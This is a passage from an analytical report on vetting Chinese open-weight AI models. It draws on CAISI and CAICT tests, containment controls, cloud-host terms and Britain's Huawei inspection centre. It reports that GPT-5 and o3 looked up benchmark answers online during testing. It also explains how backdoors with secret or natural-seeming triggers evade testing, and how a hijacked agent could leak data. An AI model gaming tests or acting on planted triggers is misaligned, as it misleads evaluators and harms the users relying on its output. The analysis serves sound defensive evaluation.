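CAISI also measures how often a model repeats the Chinese government's positions. As Remler describes, the testers ask each model 190 questions about China's history, politics and foreign relations, in both Chinese and English. The topics range from the Tiananmen Square massacre to China's invasion of Vietnam in the 1970s. Each question has a list of official talking points, and the model's score is the average share of them that its answers reflect. An answer that endorses one of four talking points, for example, scores 25%. Because CAISI ran the weights itself, the score reflects the model's training and excludes the effect of any filter in the developer's app.

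OpenAI's and Anthropic's models scored between 1.4% and 3.6%. The original DeepSeek-R1 scored 9.3% in Chinese and 0.9% in English. R1-0528, released four months later, scored 25.7% in Chinese and 15.9% in English.

The evidence is mixed for Remler's conclusion, drawn from these and later figures, that Chinese models follow the party line more closely with each generation. DeepSeek V3.1 came out after R1-0528, yet Ticong reports that it scored only 12% in Chinese and 5% in English. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking scored about 26% in Chinese in December 2025 but only 7% in English, and CAISI found it minimally censored in Spanish and Arabic. CAISI had enlarged its set of questions by then and warned that the new scores were not directly comparable with the old ones.

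Because this behavior varies by language, a Spanish publisher using K2 Thinking would see much less of it than a newspaper in Taiwan, and a firm that uses the model to check spreadsheets might never see it. Remler worries that the effects may spread beyond politics, and cites findings by the security firm CrowdStrike that politically sensitive prompts made DeepSeek-R1 write less secure code. The published scores cover only Chinese narratives, so a ministry in Brazil can't use them to check whether American models favor Washington.

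### Gaps in the published tests

CAISI's coverage varies considerably between models. By August 2026 it had published five assessments of Chinese models, including the joint one.

| Models | Published | General ability | Hijacking | Safeguards | State narratives | Search for backdoors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528, V3.1 | September 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | None reported |
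| Kimi K2 Thinking | December 2025 | Yes | No | No | Yes | None reported |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | Yes | No | No | No | None reported |
| GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | None reported |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | Cyber only | No | Cyber only | No | None reported |

The last column matters most to the argument with supporters of exclusion. Remler lists "the presence of backdoors", along with jailbreaks and hijacking, among the things standards could measure. But a hijacking test measures whether a stranger can misdirect the model and isn't designed to detect behavior the developer planted. A model could resist all 31 public attacks and still respond to a secret phrase. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House committee on China, likewise found that Chinese models may differ in ways that ordinary evaluations don't detect.

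Results for downloaded weights also may not apply to a developer's hosted service. CAISI did not use Z.ai's or DeepSeek's APIs and warned that testing them might give different results, especially on security and safeguards. The developer's own filters might make the service safer than the weights alone, but Remler points out that customers have no technical way to check that the model they are using is the one the developer advertised.

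CAISI compared GLM-5.2's bare weights with American models that had their developers' extra safeguards switched on. This is fair to a company choosing between self-hosting GLM-5.2 and paying for Claude, since those are the two things it would get, but it is less fair as a comparison of the models themselves. CAISI also did not test derivatives, such as a version of GLM-5.2 that a vendor has trained on its own customer records and uses in its product.

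### Chinese tests of Chinese models

Chinese institutions test these models too, and some of their findings are unflattering. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government research institute, published safety assessments of 15 models in July 2025. Nine were from Alibaba's Qwen family, four from Zhipu's GLM family and two from DeepSeek. CAICT rated two of the 15 high risk, nine medium, three low and one "controllable", according to *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026) in ChinAI, a newsletter by the political scientist Jeff Ding.

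Buyers can do very little with these results because CAICT left most of them anonymous. It also reported that harmful output from one Chinese reasoning model had risen 200% under manipulation, but didn't name the model. For its 2026 round, CAICT invited companies to register their models and promised to issue certificates and publish the results, but a developer that expects a bad result may not register.

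Even so, CAICT's work weakens the claim that concern about Chinese models is an American invention. It also gives supporters of testing a reason to insist on published results. Developers disclose little. The research firm SemiAnalysis looked at 857 models released by nine Chinese companies since 2021 and found published safety results for only 31, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). Results for only nine of those were available by launch day. The companies may have tested more models in private, but customers can't tell whether they did.

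### Whether to trust the tester

CAISI is part of a government that wants American companies to win. When it published its DeepSeek results, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind" and called reliance on foreign AI dangerous. The administration has told CAISI to assess the state of international competition as well as security. Remler's article ends with a call to "degrade" China's AI developers, an aim that is hard to reconcile with designing a neutral standard.

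*美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026), published on the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网), includes a translation of *Red Lines*. In their introduction, the editors told readers that such threat claims ultimately serve to lobby the American state to suppress China. But they did not dispute any particular test result, and a tester with a motive can still get accurate results.

Critics can make a more specific objection to the cost comparisons. In 2025 NIST announced that DeepSeek's models "cost more to use than comparable U.S. models", based on a finding that one American model cost 35% less on average for similar performance. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identifies that model as GPT-5 mini. A comparison with one inexpensive model is weak evidence for a headline about American models in general.

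CAISI explained how it chose an American model to compare with DeepSeek V4 Pro on cost. It excluded models that performed significantly worse or cost significantly more per token, which left only GPT-5.4 mini, and then compared the costs of tasks that both models had solved. DeepSeek's model was cheaper on five of seven tests, with results ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. Because of this filter, the comparison doesn't show how much a customer might save by switching from a more expensive American model, but this time CAISI published a result that favored the Chinese developer.

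The private tests are harder to judge because outsiders can't repeat them. Nobody outside CAISI can check whether PortBench happens to suit American models. CAISI's reason for secrecy is sound, since a test stops measuring ability once models have seen the answers. Public tests are open to a similar problem. When CAISI reviewed test transcripts, it found that GPT-5 had looked up answers on the internet in three cases and OpenAI's o3 had in one. It found no such cases among the DeepSeek models it reviewed, so the problem inflated American scores.

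CAISI also committed to its set of tests before seeing V4 Pro's results, so it could not pick the ones on which DeepSeek did badly. One of the private tests, ARC-AGI-2, provides an outside check because it comes from a separate foundation. V4 Pro trailed GPT-5.5 on it by 33 points, almost the same as its gap on PortBench.

Other testers have reached broadly similar conclusions about cyber ability. In an evaluation published in October 2026, Japan's AI Safety Institute found GLM-5.3 more than twice as capable as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the best closed models. CAISI had judged the earlier GLM-5.2 about level with an American model four months older.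 The two estimates of the lag concern different models and use different methods, but nothing in them suggests that CAISI exaggerates it.

There is less outside evidence on hijacking. GLM-5.2's good result comes from a private CAISI test, and the public competition was a joint project with CAISI. Standing joint assessments with allied governments, which Remler suggests, would help, particularly if the partners could run the private tests themselves. A European ministry might still prefer its own testers, as Britain did when it arranged its own inspection of Huawei's equipment. A company can run its own test without waiting for either. CAISI has published its improvements to AgentDojo, the hijacking test developed at ETH Zurich. An engineer can add the company's own tasks and tools to the test and run it on both the candidate model and the one already in use.

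## The case for the same rules whatever the origin

Supporters of common rules think a model's job, rather than its developer's nationality, should determine what an organization lets it read, send and do. A model that drafts replies to patients would face the same restrictions whether it came from Alibaba, OpenAI or a local start-up.

The technical argument for uniform rules is that a model's weights are data, much like an enormous spreadsheet. A separate program loads the numbers, uses them to process the user's text and returns the result. The weights can't open a network connection, so a model on a company's own machines has no means of its own to send anything to a developer in Hangzhou or San Francisco. Jason Martin, a researcher at the security firm HiddenLayer, said in Gradient Flow's *Are Chinese open-weights Models a Hidden Security Risk?*, "There's nothing intrinsic in the weights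 that says it's going to compromise you."

The formula for exclusion, p × L > C, helps explain why this approach appeals to people who distrust both bans and tests. Exclusion and testing are ways to lower p, the chance of a breach, but a company can only guess at p for a hidden backdoor. Containment lowers L, the loss, which a company can estimate from its own records. If tight permissions cut the possible loss in the earlier example from $10 million to $100,000, the $48,600 premium for an American model would be worth paying only if p exceeded 48.6%, rather than 0.5%. The controls also cost money, but the company would need most of them for an American model anyway.

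### Who holds this view

The best-known statement against restrictions is *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter dated July 24, 2026, which Microsoft published on its website. Kimi K3's debut prompted the letter, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Lichtenberg (2026) counted 25 companies behind it at first, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Palantir. By August 3 there were more than 270.

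The signatories argue that open weights let customers "control their own data", evaluate models themselves and run them wherever they need to. They concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", since a developer can't recall released weights and modified versions are hard to trace. But they argue against prohibiting open weights and want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, shared the letter in his first post on X and added that open models "strengthen safety and cybersecurity" (Fortune, 2026).

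The letter never mentions China, and signing it doesn't commit a company to any particular control. A company could sign it and still refuse to use Chinese models. Many signatories also gain from open models. Nvidia sells the chips that run them, and Microsoft, Amazon and Google rent out the computers.

Anthropic, which sells closed models, didn't sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on July 27 in a statement on Anthropic's website that the company had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". He argued that banning American businesses from using Chinese models wouldn't prevent cyberattacks or biological attacks, because the attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He wrote that open weights may be riskier than closed ones, but that for this purpose "it does not matter whether they come from China or anywhere else". He would require every sufficiently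 capable model, open or closed, to undergo safety testing before release.

Amodei disputed the signatories' claim that wide access helps defenders. He wrote that a capable model might let someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while preparing a defense would take years. He also wants to keep advanced chips out of China and stop Chinese companies from training models on the output of American models at industrial scale. Those measures address the military power of an authoritarian state, which he considers a separate problem from which models American businesses use.

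Neither document is much help to a hospital choosing a model for discharge summaries. *Unlocking the Weights*, from the law firm Cooley, is more practical. It advises clients to treat foreign origin as part of "standard diligence" rather than "as a bar to adoption", and to choose between self-hosting and a third-party host according to how sensitive the data is. It still tells them to check the developer's ownership and jurisdiction, so a model's origin can affect the result even though every model goes through the same procedure.

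Supporters most readily cite evidence from security researchers. According to Gradient Flow, HiddenLayer examined DeepSeek-R1 and found no country-specific backdoors or vulnerabilities. *DeepSeek-R1 Architecture* (Evans, 2025) describes how HiddenLayer mapped the model's computational graph, the arrangement of mathematical operations through which text passes, and compared it with those of nearly 50,000 public models to help companies notice R1 running on their systems without approval. The finding is weaker than it sounds because such a map can expose a backdoor built into the graph, but not one instilled by training, which changes only the model's weights. When R1 appeared, HiddenLayer itself advised holding off until someone had vetted it properly.

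Hartford points out in *The Demonization of DeepSeek* that CAISI's 2025 evaluation contains no evidence of backdoors, but CAISI didn't report looking for any.

### Containing a model

Self-hosting keeps prompts and documents away from the developer and any outside host. It also protects against a cutoff, since neither Moonshot nor the Chinese government can withdraw a file already on the company's disks. But it takes extra work, and Cooley warns that the company may have nobody to compensate it if the model's output infringes a copyright or injures someone.

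A model can send data out only through the software around it. For example, an agent with a web browser can leak a customer's account number by including it in a web address it requests. Malware on the server could also leak the number. An administrator can prevent most of this by setting the firewall to refuse every outgoing connection except those to a short list of approved addresses. This works whether the cause is a backdoor, a hijacking or an ordinary mistake, although data can still leave through an approved address, such as the company's own email server.

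A safe file format protects the computer that loads the model. Microsoft (2026) warns that an attacker can hide malware in a model file so that just loading it runs the attacker's code. Older models often come as pickle files, a Python format that can carry instructions as well as data. The safetensors format holds only numbers and their labels, so it removes that danger from the weights.

Kimi K3's weights are in safetensors, but loading the model can still run code that comes with it. Hugging Face's instructions for loading K3 with Transformers, a popular software library, include the setting "trust_remote_code=True", which lets the library run Python files supplied with the model. HiddenLayer found Python files beside DeepSeek-R1's weights too. Engineers can read these files, unlike weights, and should do so before turning the setting on. The same Hugging Face page also gives commands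 for two other programs, vLLM and SGLang, and those commands don't include the setting.

Keeping to one version of a model ensures that the organization uses the one it tested. An engineer records each file's hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file, and checks it before loading. The saved copy still has any flaws the model had when it was downloaded, including any backdoor. With a hosted model, the customer depends on the host to keep the version unchanged. Microsoft lets customers turn on automatic updates for some models, so the version in use may differ from the one tested last month. It also eventually retires old models.

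Minimal permissions limit the damage an agent can do. An agent that sorts invoices only needs to read the invoice folder. By contrast, OpenClaw, a popular open-source assistant that runs on the user's own computer, can manage calendars, browse the web and execute system commands. HiddenLayer's researchers warn that an attacker who hijacks it could steal passwords and data or sabotage the machine. Running the assistant locally doesn't help much, because its permissions make the attack worthwhile.

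Human review covers actions that an agent must be allowed to take but that could do serious harm if wrong. For example, the agent prepares a payment and an employee approves it. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, already requires customers who use any model it offers for consequential decisions, such as diagnoses, hiring or loans, to assess the risks and add suitable human oversight and testing. An employee who approves 400 payments a day will probably stop reading them, so a sensible rule would send only unusual or large ones for approval.

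### What leaves the container

A model can stay within all these limits and still do harm through its answers, because people copy its code into products, follow its advice and base decisions on its summaries. Once a programmer adds a model's code to a banking app, that code runs with the app's access to accounts, and the firewall around the model doesn't restrict it.

CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1 wrote less secure code after politically sensitive prompts, though in many cases its code was about as good as that of other leading models of the time. This doesn't show that anyone planted the behavior, because training the model to avoid certain subjects could have accidentally made its code worse. Either way, self-hosting the model and blocking its network connection would not have prevented the problem.

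Cooley recommends human review and code-scanning software for this problem. Both help, and companies should also use them on code from American models and their own staff. But suppose a model puts a security flaw into one code change in 1,000, and reviewers catch 80% of those flaws. A company that accepts 50,000 changes a year would still release ten flaws. If someone planted the flaws deliberately, reviewers would probably catch fewer, because the attacker would have designed them to look like ordinary code.

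Summaries are harder to check than code. A manager who reads a one-page summary of a 60-page contract can't see what the model left out without reading the contract, which defeats the purpose of the summary. Checking a sample of summaries should reveal a model that is careless in general, but it is unlikely to catch one that misleads only when a particular company's name appears.

Supporters of common rules can reply that all models make mistakes and that the same checks apply to all of them. That is a good answer for accidental errors, but deliberate ones depend on whether somebody has a reason to plant them, and a developer's home country is relevant evidence of that. A defense contractor has good reason to ask who would want a flaw in its software, while a bakery chain that uses the same model to write menus has much less to worry about. The case for common rules is therefore most convincing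 where a person can easily check the output or where little depends on it. For other uses, common rules have to rely partly on testing, which may catch only some planted behavior, or on trust in the developer.

### Whether cloud hosts fill the gap

Organizations that rent a model from Microsoft, Amazon or Google get little assurance from the hosts' own terms.

Microsoft's documentation confirms the statement that Just Security quoted. The models that "have not been evaluated by Microsoft" make up most of its catalog of more than 1,900. They include Anthropic's models as well as those from Hugging Face, so Microsoft divides the catalog on commercial rather than national grounds. It describes the unevaluated models as "typically validated by providers themselves" and tells customers to run their own safety evaluations on models in either group.

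Microsoft runs a separate security check only on its "highest-visibility" models. Its blog post on securing its model catalog lists malware scans, tests for known vulnerabilities, a search for tampering and "backdoor detection". Its examples of backdoors are code execution and network calls, which are properties of malicious software. A model trained to write bad code on a secret cue does neither. Microsoft's experts examined DeepSeek-R1 more thoroughly, reading its source code and attacking it as an adversary would. The company admits that no scan can catch everything and advises customers to base their trust "above all" on their own view of the provider, which is hard to reconcile with disregarding who made the model.

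Amazon has been quick to offer Chinese models. On February 10, 2026, it added six open-weight models from the Chinese families DeepSeek, MiniMax, GLM, Kimi and Qwen to Bedrock, its model-hosting service, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock adds support for six fully-managed open weights models* (2026). Amazon sells DeepSeek's and Qwen's models itself but classes them, like Google's Gemma models, as "Third-Party Content", according to AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock*. Under the AWS customer agreement, Amazon doesn't guarantee that such content is free of harmful components, and it generally limits its liability to what the customer paid for the service in the previous 12 months. When Amazon launched DeepSeek-R1 in 2025, it "strongly" recommended that customers add Amazon's filters and evaluate the model, according to Virtualization Review's *AWS First Cloud Giant to Offer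 DeepSeek R1* (2025).

Customers can't always do the testing that hosts leave to them. Luma AI, another developer on Bedrock, prohibits customers from running security tests on its service or publishing benchmark results. A buyer should check the terms for such a ban before planning an evaluation.

Google Cloud staff test the software that runs the models and scan featured partners' files to confirm they are authentic. For models from Hugging Face, Google relies on scans by Hugging Face and its contractor. Google blocks models that the scans find unsafe, but customers can still run those marked suspicious or able to execute remote code. Google also lets an administrator approve a list of vetted models and block all others, which is a simple way for an organization to enforce its own decisions.

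None of these terms guarantees that anyone has looked for planted behavior. The large hosts can offer isolation. Microsoft says its hosted models have no connection to their developers while running, so a customer's prompts don't reach DeepSeek. But hosts also have failures. In September 2025, Google discovered that it had sent some responses from third-party models to the wrong recipients, according to Google Cloud's *Security bulletins*. Google has since fixed the fault, which was unrelated to the models' origin.

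### Kimi K3's licence

K3's licence, posted on Hugging Face, affects which hosts can offer the model. If a company sells access to models as a service and, together with its affiliates, took in more than $20 million over any 12 consecutive months, it must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use of K3. Interconnected, a technology blog, calls the threshold "comically low" because almost every cloud platform that resells models exceeds it.

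A bank that runs K3 for its own staff doesn't need an agreement, since the licence exempts internal use. Neither does a software company that only builds K3 into a feature of its product. K3 keeps K2's rule about displaying the model's name in very large products. Moonshot provides the model "as is", without warranty.

Willison noted that seven providers were offering K3 through OpenRouter on the day Moonshot released the weights. The three largest cloud companies took longer. Moonshot was in early talks with Microsoft, Amazon and Google and wanted up to 30% of their revenue from K3, according to Channel Insider's *Moonshot AI Seeks 30% Kimi K3 Revenue Share From US Cloud Giants*, which cited a Reuters report. Under such a deal, a customer's prompts could stay on American servers while Moonshot, in Beijing, received part of the customer's payment.

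A customer who rents K3 should ask the host whether it has an agreement with Moonshot, because a host without one might have to withdraw the model. The customer should also read the licence itself, because NVIDIA's trial page for K3 lists a "Modified MIT License", the name Moonshot used for its earlier, looser terms.

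## What inspecting Huawei equipment found

The longest public trial of inspecting a distrusted supplier's equipment began in November 2010, when the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) opened in Banbury, Oxfordshire. Huawei, a Chinese company, sold equipment to Britain's phone and broadband operators, and the British government worried about relying on it for critical networks. The two sides agreed to open the centre so that engineers could look for security flaws in the products British operators used.

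Huawei owned and funded HCSEC, but GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, directed the centre's technical work, later through its National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). Permanent staff needed the same security clearance as members of the intelligence services. The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2016* describes how hard this made recruitment. Between April and December 2015, 359 people applied for jobs and nine accepted offers, but one of the nine then dropped out. HCSEC had 30 employees at the time and never had many more than 40.

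The Oversight Board began in 2014. GCHQ's head of cybersecurity chaired it, a Huawei executive was deputy chair, and the other members came from government and the telecoms industry. GCHQ had the final say if members disagreed. Each year the accountants Ernst & Young checked whether HCSEC was operating independently of Huawei's headquarters. They found some lapses, such as three reports on low-impact flaws that reached Huawei before the NCSC or the operators, but the board remained satisfied that HCSEC was independent.

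HCSEC had unusually good access. Huawei sent it source code and hardware, and operators supplied the settings they used in their networks. At a meeting in Shanghai in June 2018, NCSC officials chose a software component and had Huawei's engineers search the company's live development database for it.

### The verdicts

HCSEC carried out two main kinds of inspection. A product evaluation examined a single product, often with automated tools. A solution evaluation was a deeper attempt to attack a copy of an operator's network containing several Huawei products.

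| Year of work | Product evaluations | Solution evaluations | Board's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 10 | 4 | Risks "sufficiently mitigated" |
| 2017 | 27 | 3 | "Limited assurance" |
| 2018 | 39 | 3 | "Limited assurance", no material progress |
| 2019 | 42 | 4 | "Limited assurance", limited progress |
| 2020 | 24 | 5 | Progress on known faults, "no overall improvement" in quality |

In *Huawei cyber security evaluation centre* (2017), the HCSEC Oversight Board also judged the risks in 2016 to be "sufficiently mitigated". Commsrisk, a telecoms trade site, noted that the board's next report was the first not to give Huawei's technology a clean bill of health.

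HCSEC told operators about several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues in 2018, and significantly more in 2019. These totals are a poor measure of whether Huawei's products were getting worse, because a less thorough inspection would have found fewer problems. In the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2020* (2020), the NCSC attributed the increase to HCSEC's growing skill and to a few badly written components.

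### Matching the source code to the equipment

The verdict changed in 2018 mainly because HCSEC couldn't show it had been inspecting the right software. Programmers write source code, which people can read. A program called a compiler then turns it into a binary, the file of machine instructions that the equipment runs. HCSEC's engineers studied the source code, but British networks ran binaries that Huawei had compiled in China.

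To confirm that the source code matched the software Huawei had shipped, HCSEC needed to compile the code itself and get an equivalent binary. Its engineers first tried this in 2011 and failed because Huawei's headquarters had been sending only the code for features that British operators had bought. Huawei promised in December 2016 to send all the code and finished doing so in 2017. HCSEC found that every new package contained more code than before. The board had therefore issued its favorable verdict on 2015 when HCSEC didn't have all the code.

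Even with the full code, neither HCSEC nor Huawei could reproduce the binaries. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2019* (2019) attributes this to leftovers from earlier jobs on the computers where Huawei compiled its software, and to some compilers that could produce different output from the same input. After much effort, they got one broadband product to compile repeatably, but no British operator could install that version because it depended on other software versions they weren't using.

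This problem undermined the rest of the work, because finding no backdoor in the source code is reassuring only if the network runs that code. Someone at Huawei could have added a malicious function just before compiling, and HCSEC might have read every line of source code without seeing it. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2018* (2018) gives the missing link between source code and binaries as the reason for offering only limited assurance.

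The number of versions also made inspection harder. In 2019, four British operators were using five versions of Huawei's 5G base station, and HCSEC had to analyze each. Huawei said all five came from one global product line, but the NCSC had no evidence of this, so HCSEC couldn't rely on inspections done in other countries.

HCSEC had matched eight builds by the end of 2019. Huawei committed to providing matching code for all official versions of the network products it sold in Britain from December 2020. A match proves that HCSEC inspected the right code, but that code could still be insecure.

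### Bad engineering

Most of the flaws were ordinary, such as default passwords, weak cryptography and programs that a malformed message could crash. In one version of the software for a 4G base station, HCSEC found 70 complete copies of OpenSSL, a free encryption library, and 304 partial ones. A later version had six complete copies and 17 partial ones, but it still appeared to contain code with ten publicly known vulnerabilities, some dating back to 2006.

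Huawei had told its programmers to use safe versions of certain functions that copy data in memory. HCSEC found places where a programmer had kept the safe function's name but made it call the unsafe one. The board suggested that some developers might be hiding bad practice instead of fixing it. An automated check that looked only for the names of unsafe functions would have missed these calls.

In 2019 HCSEC found critical vulnerabilities in broadband equipment, and operators had to take what the board called "extraordinary action" to protect their networks. Huawei issued a fix on time, but it included a command that switched off other layers of protection.

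The NCSC believed that poor engineering, rather than Chinese state interference, had caused the defects, and warned that a range of attackers could exploit them. Careless engineering was therefore also a national security problem, and Huawei's nationality had little bearing on it.

Inspection led to repairs. Huawei promised to spend $2 billion over five years to improve its software engineering, although the NCSC never saw a credible plan for the money. According to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2021* (2021), Huawei fixed all the vulnerabilities that HCSEC reported in 2020, as well as the broadband flaws from the year before. Huawei and the operators also made good progress on replacing an outdated operating system. But HCSEC kept finding the same kinds of problem in the products it examined.

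### What inspection could not settle

The NCSC's statement about state interference covered only the defects that HCSEC had found, so it didn't rule out a backdoor that HCSEC had missed. Inspectors would also have trouble recognizing a backdoor disguised as a common programming mistake, particularly among hundreds of real mistakes.

Inspection also couldn't show what the Chinese government might order Huawei to do later. The NCSC's advice to operators on high-risk vendors (NCSC, 2020) gave several reasons for putting Huawei in that category. One was its poor engineering, which Huawei could have fixed. But the NCSC also cited two reasons that even perfect source code would not have removed: Chinese cyberattacks on the UK, and China's National Intelligence Law, under which Beijing could order Huawei to act against British interests.

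The NCSC therefore combined inspection with limits on the use of high-risk vendors' equipment. It advised operators to keep these vendors out of sensitive government networks and out of the network core, which controls the rest of the network. Elsewhere in new 5G and fiber networks, a high-risk vendor could supply up to 35% of a given type of equipment, under a plan the NCSC supervised. The NCSC told operators not to assume that all high-risk vendors were Chinese.

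The HCSEC board measured Huawei against "industry good practice" but published no equivalent inspections of its main competitors, Ericsson and Nokia. Huawei's code may well have been worse than theirs, but a buyer can't tell from the reports by how much. By 2021 the NCSC was looking to a new telecoms security law to improve every vendor's equipment, which is close to what supporters of common rules want for AI models.

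### Why the UK ordered Huawei's removal

The inspection findings did not lead directly to the ban. In January 2020, after two reports had offered only limited assurance, ministers still decided to let Huawei supply part of Britain's 5G networks. The government's security experts knew about the engineering problems but believed they could manage the risk.

The United States restricted sales of American technology to Huawei in 2019. On May 15, 2020, it extended the restrictions to chips that Huawei had designed, or that other companies made for it, with American software or equipment. According to the NCSC's analysis, Huawei would have to redesign its products around other companies' chips or develop chipmaking tools that didn't yet exist in mature form. HCSEC would then have to evaluate unfamiliar products, and possibly the new tools as well. The NCSC thought gaining confidence in the new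 equipment would be extremely difficult, and perhaps impossible.

The sanctions also threatened HCSEC. It was part of Huawei's British subsidiary, which was on the American sanctions list, so Huawei might no longer have been able to send products and designs to HCSEC. Huawei and the NCSC moved HCSEC into a separate company that November to keep it running.

On July 14, ministers banned operators from buying new Huawei 5G equipment after the end of 2020 and ordered them to remove all Huawei equipment from their 5G networks by the end of 2027. The UK government's *Huawei to be removed from UK 5G networks by 2027* says ministers acted "in response to new US sanctions". The Oversight Board said it had no input into that year's policy decisions.

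The NCSC's analysis, which drew partly on the inspection record, supports the ban on new purchases well. Huawei's past engineering gave the NCSC little confidence that the company could safely redesign its products. But the analysis gives much less reason to remove equipment already in use. The NCSC was still willing to supervise existing 5G equipment, and it warned that quickly replacing all of Huawei's mobile and fixed-network equipment would be riskier than keeping it. Ministers avoided some of that danger by allowing seven years for the removal and limiting the order to 5G.

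Politics probably explains part of the difference. Meyer (2020), in *The U.K. is finally banning Huawei’s 5G equipment*, reports pressure from Washington and many members of the governing Conservative Party. The Observer (reprinted in the Taipei Times, 2020) reported that British officials had privately told Huawei the ban was partly "geopolitical" and gave the impression that they might revisit it if President Trump lost the next election. Bloomberg noted that the Observer didn't say how it knew this. The government maintained that it had relied on the NCSC's technical assessment, while Trump said he had personally intervened.

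The same sanctions affected Huawei's fiber broadband equipment, but the government let operators keep buying it for a transition period of up to two years because Nokia was the only other established supplier. The NCSC considered dependence on a single company the greater risk.

### How far the comparison with AI models goes

Inspectors could learn much more from Huawei's source code than they can from a model's weights. When HCSEC found an unsafe function with a safe name, it could show Huawei the line to change. Weights have no such lines, though researchers have some methods for inspecting them. A model's closest equivalent to source code is its training data and training code.

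A company that self-hosts an open-weight model avoids the matching problem HCSEC had for most of its first decade, because it can test the same file it will run. Customers of a hosted service are worse off than HCSEC was, because they have neither weights nor code to inspect.

Confirming how a developer made the weights is much harder, because it would mean repeating the training, at great expense and usually without the original data. Even with Huawei's help, HCSEC struggled to repeat a compilation, which is far simpler than training a model.

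HCSEC also worked slowly compared with the pace of AI releases. The NCSC wanted it to evaluate every relevant product at least once every two years, and in 2019 its staff of about 39 completed 42 product evaluations. Z.ai replaced GLM-5.2 with GLM-5.3 within about three months, so an inspection on HCSEC's schedule could easily finish after most customers had switched models. But CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 showed that testing a model can be much quicker than fully reviewing network software. A company can also keep using a downloaded model unchanged for years, whereas network equipment needs regular security patches.

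The largest practical difference between inspecting Huawei's equipment and vetting an AI model is the supplier's cooperation. Huawei wanted British contracts, so it paid for the inspectors, let them see its code and repaired the faults they found. A hospital that downloads a free model has no similar leverage over the developer. If the developer doesn't fix a flaw the hospital reports, the hospital has to retrain the model, work around the flaw or choose another model.

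On the other hand, the hospital doesn't need the developer's permission to run tests. HCSEC depended on Huawei for hardware, which arrived late for six of its nine requests in 2020. That year, a contractual matter also limited which products the NCSC could choose for HCSEC to examine. Neither problem can arise with weights that the hospital already has.

The comparison with AI models is weakest on what counts as a fault. HCSEC mostly looked for flaws that would let an attacker break into equipment or shut it down. A model can do harm without any such flaw, for instance by writing a misleading summary, and its correct output is often harder to define than a base station's correct behavior.

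Models are also usually easier to replace than network equipment. Britain gave its operators seven years to remove Huawei from 5G because they had to replace physical equipment across the country. A company that uses a model through an API may be able to switch in days if it has already tested an alternative. If it keeps that alternative ready, it can reasonably accept a model for low-risk work on less evidence than Britain needed for a base station.

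## Whether tests can find behavior hidden in a model

People who test AI models, like those who inspect Huawei's products, can have trouble telling a deliberate flaw from an accidental one. They see only that a model did something unwelcome, and the cause could be an ordinary defect, a side effect of training or a planted backdoor.

Ordinary defects are unintended mistakes that turn up across many kinds of request, so they are the easiest to find. If a model writes insecure code 19% of the time, a tester who asks for 15 programs has a 96% chance of getting at least one insecure one.

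Hidden behavior can be a side effect of training for another purpose, such as censorship. Chinese rules require developers to submit 2,000 test questions before a public launch, and the model must handle at least 90% of them acceptably, according to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026). CEIAS, a research institute in Bratislava, suspected that this training also affected answers unrelated to China. It asked four Chinese models the same 40 questions about each of 37 places. On politically sensitive topics, Kimi K2.5 switched from the country it was asked about to reciting Beijing's positions in about a third of its answers, and DeepSeek V3.2 did so in about a quarter.

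The language of the question also mattered. On the ten most sensitive topics, GLM-5 inserted a significant amount of official Chinese framing in 8% of its English answers and 62% of its Mandarin ones, so a tester who used only English would have seen little of it. These figures are rough because CEIAS asked each question once and had Claude grade the answers. It also reached the models through OpenRouter, whose hosts may add their own instructions.

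A model's test results can depend considerably on how it is hosted. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-R1's answers to 100 questions on China-sensitive topics differed markedly from those of a group of mostly Western models, but answers from a copy hosted by Amazon did not. A buyer should therefore test the copy it will use.

Testers can find side effects like these because they can guess where to look. A backdoor is harder to find because whoever chose its trigger wants to keep it secret.

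### What a clean result proves

Suppose a model fails on a fraction p of requests. The chance that it passes n independent tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives approximately

p = 3/n.

A company that runs 30,000 tests without a failure can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below one in 10,000. This is good evidence about ordinary defects, although a company that makes a million requests a month could still see up to 100 failures.

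The formula holds only for requests like the ones tested, so it doesn't cover a trigger that none of the 30,000 tests contained. Even if the trigger has three tokens, rather than five as in the earlier example, the same vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁵ possibilities. A tester who tries a million of them at random has a one-in-a-billion chance of finding the right one. A prompt of 1,000 tokens contains 998 three-token sequences, so a million random prompts of that length would raise the chance to only about one in a million.

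An attacker may prefer a trigger that occurs naturally, such as a date, a company's name or a country. These triggers are much easier to find than artificial ones. A tester can change the date on the test computer or add the organization's name to the instructions with little effort, and it would be careless not to. But a clean result rules out only the triggers the tester thought to try.

### A proof that some backdoors can't be found

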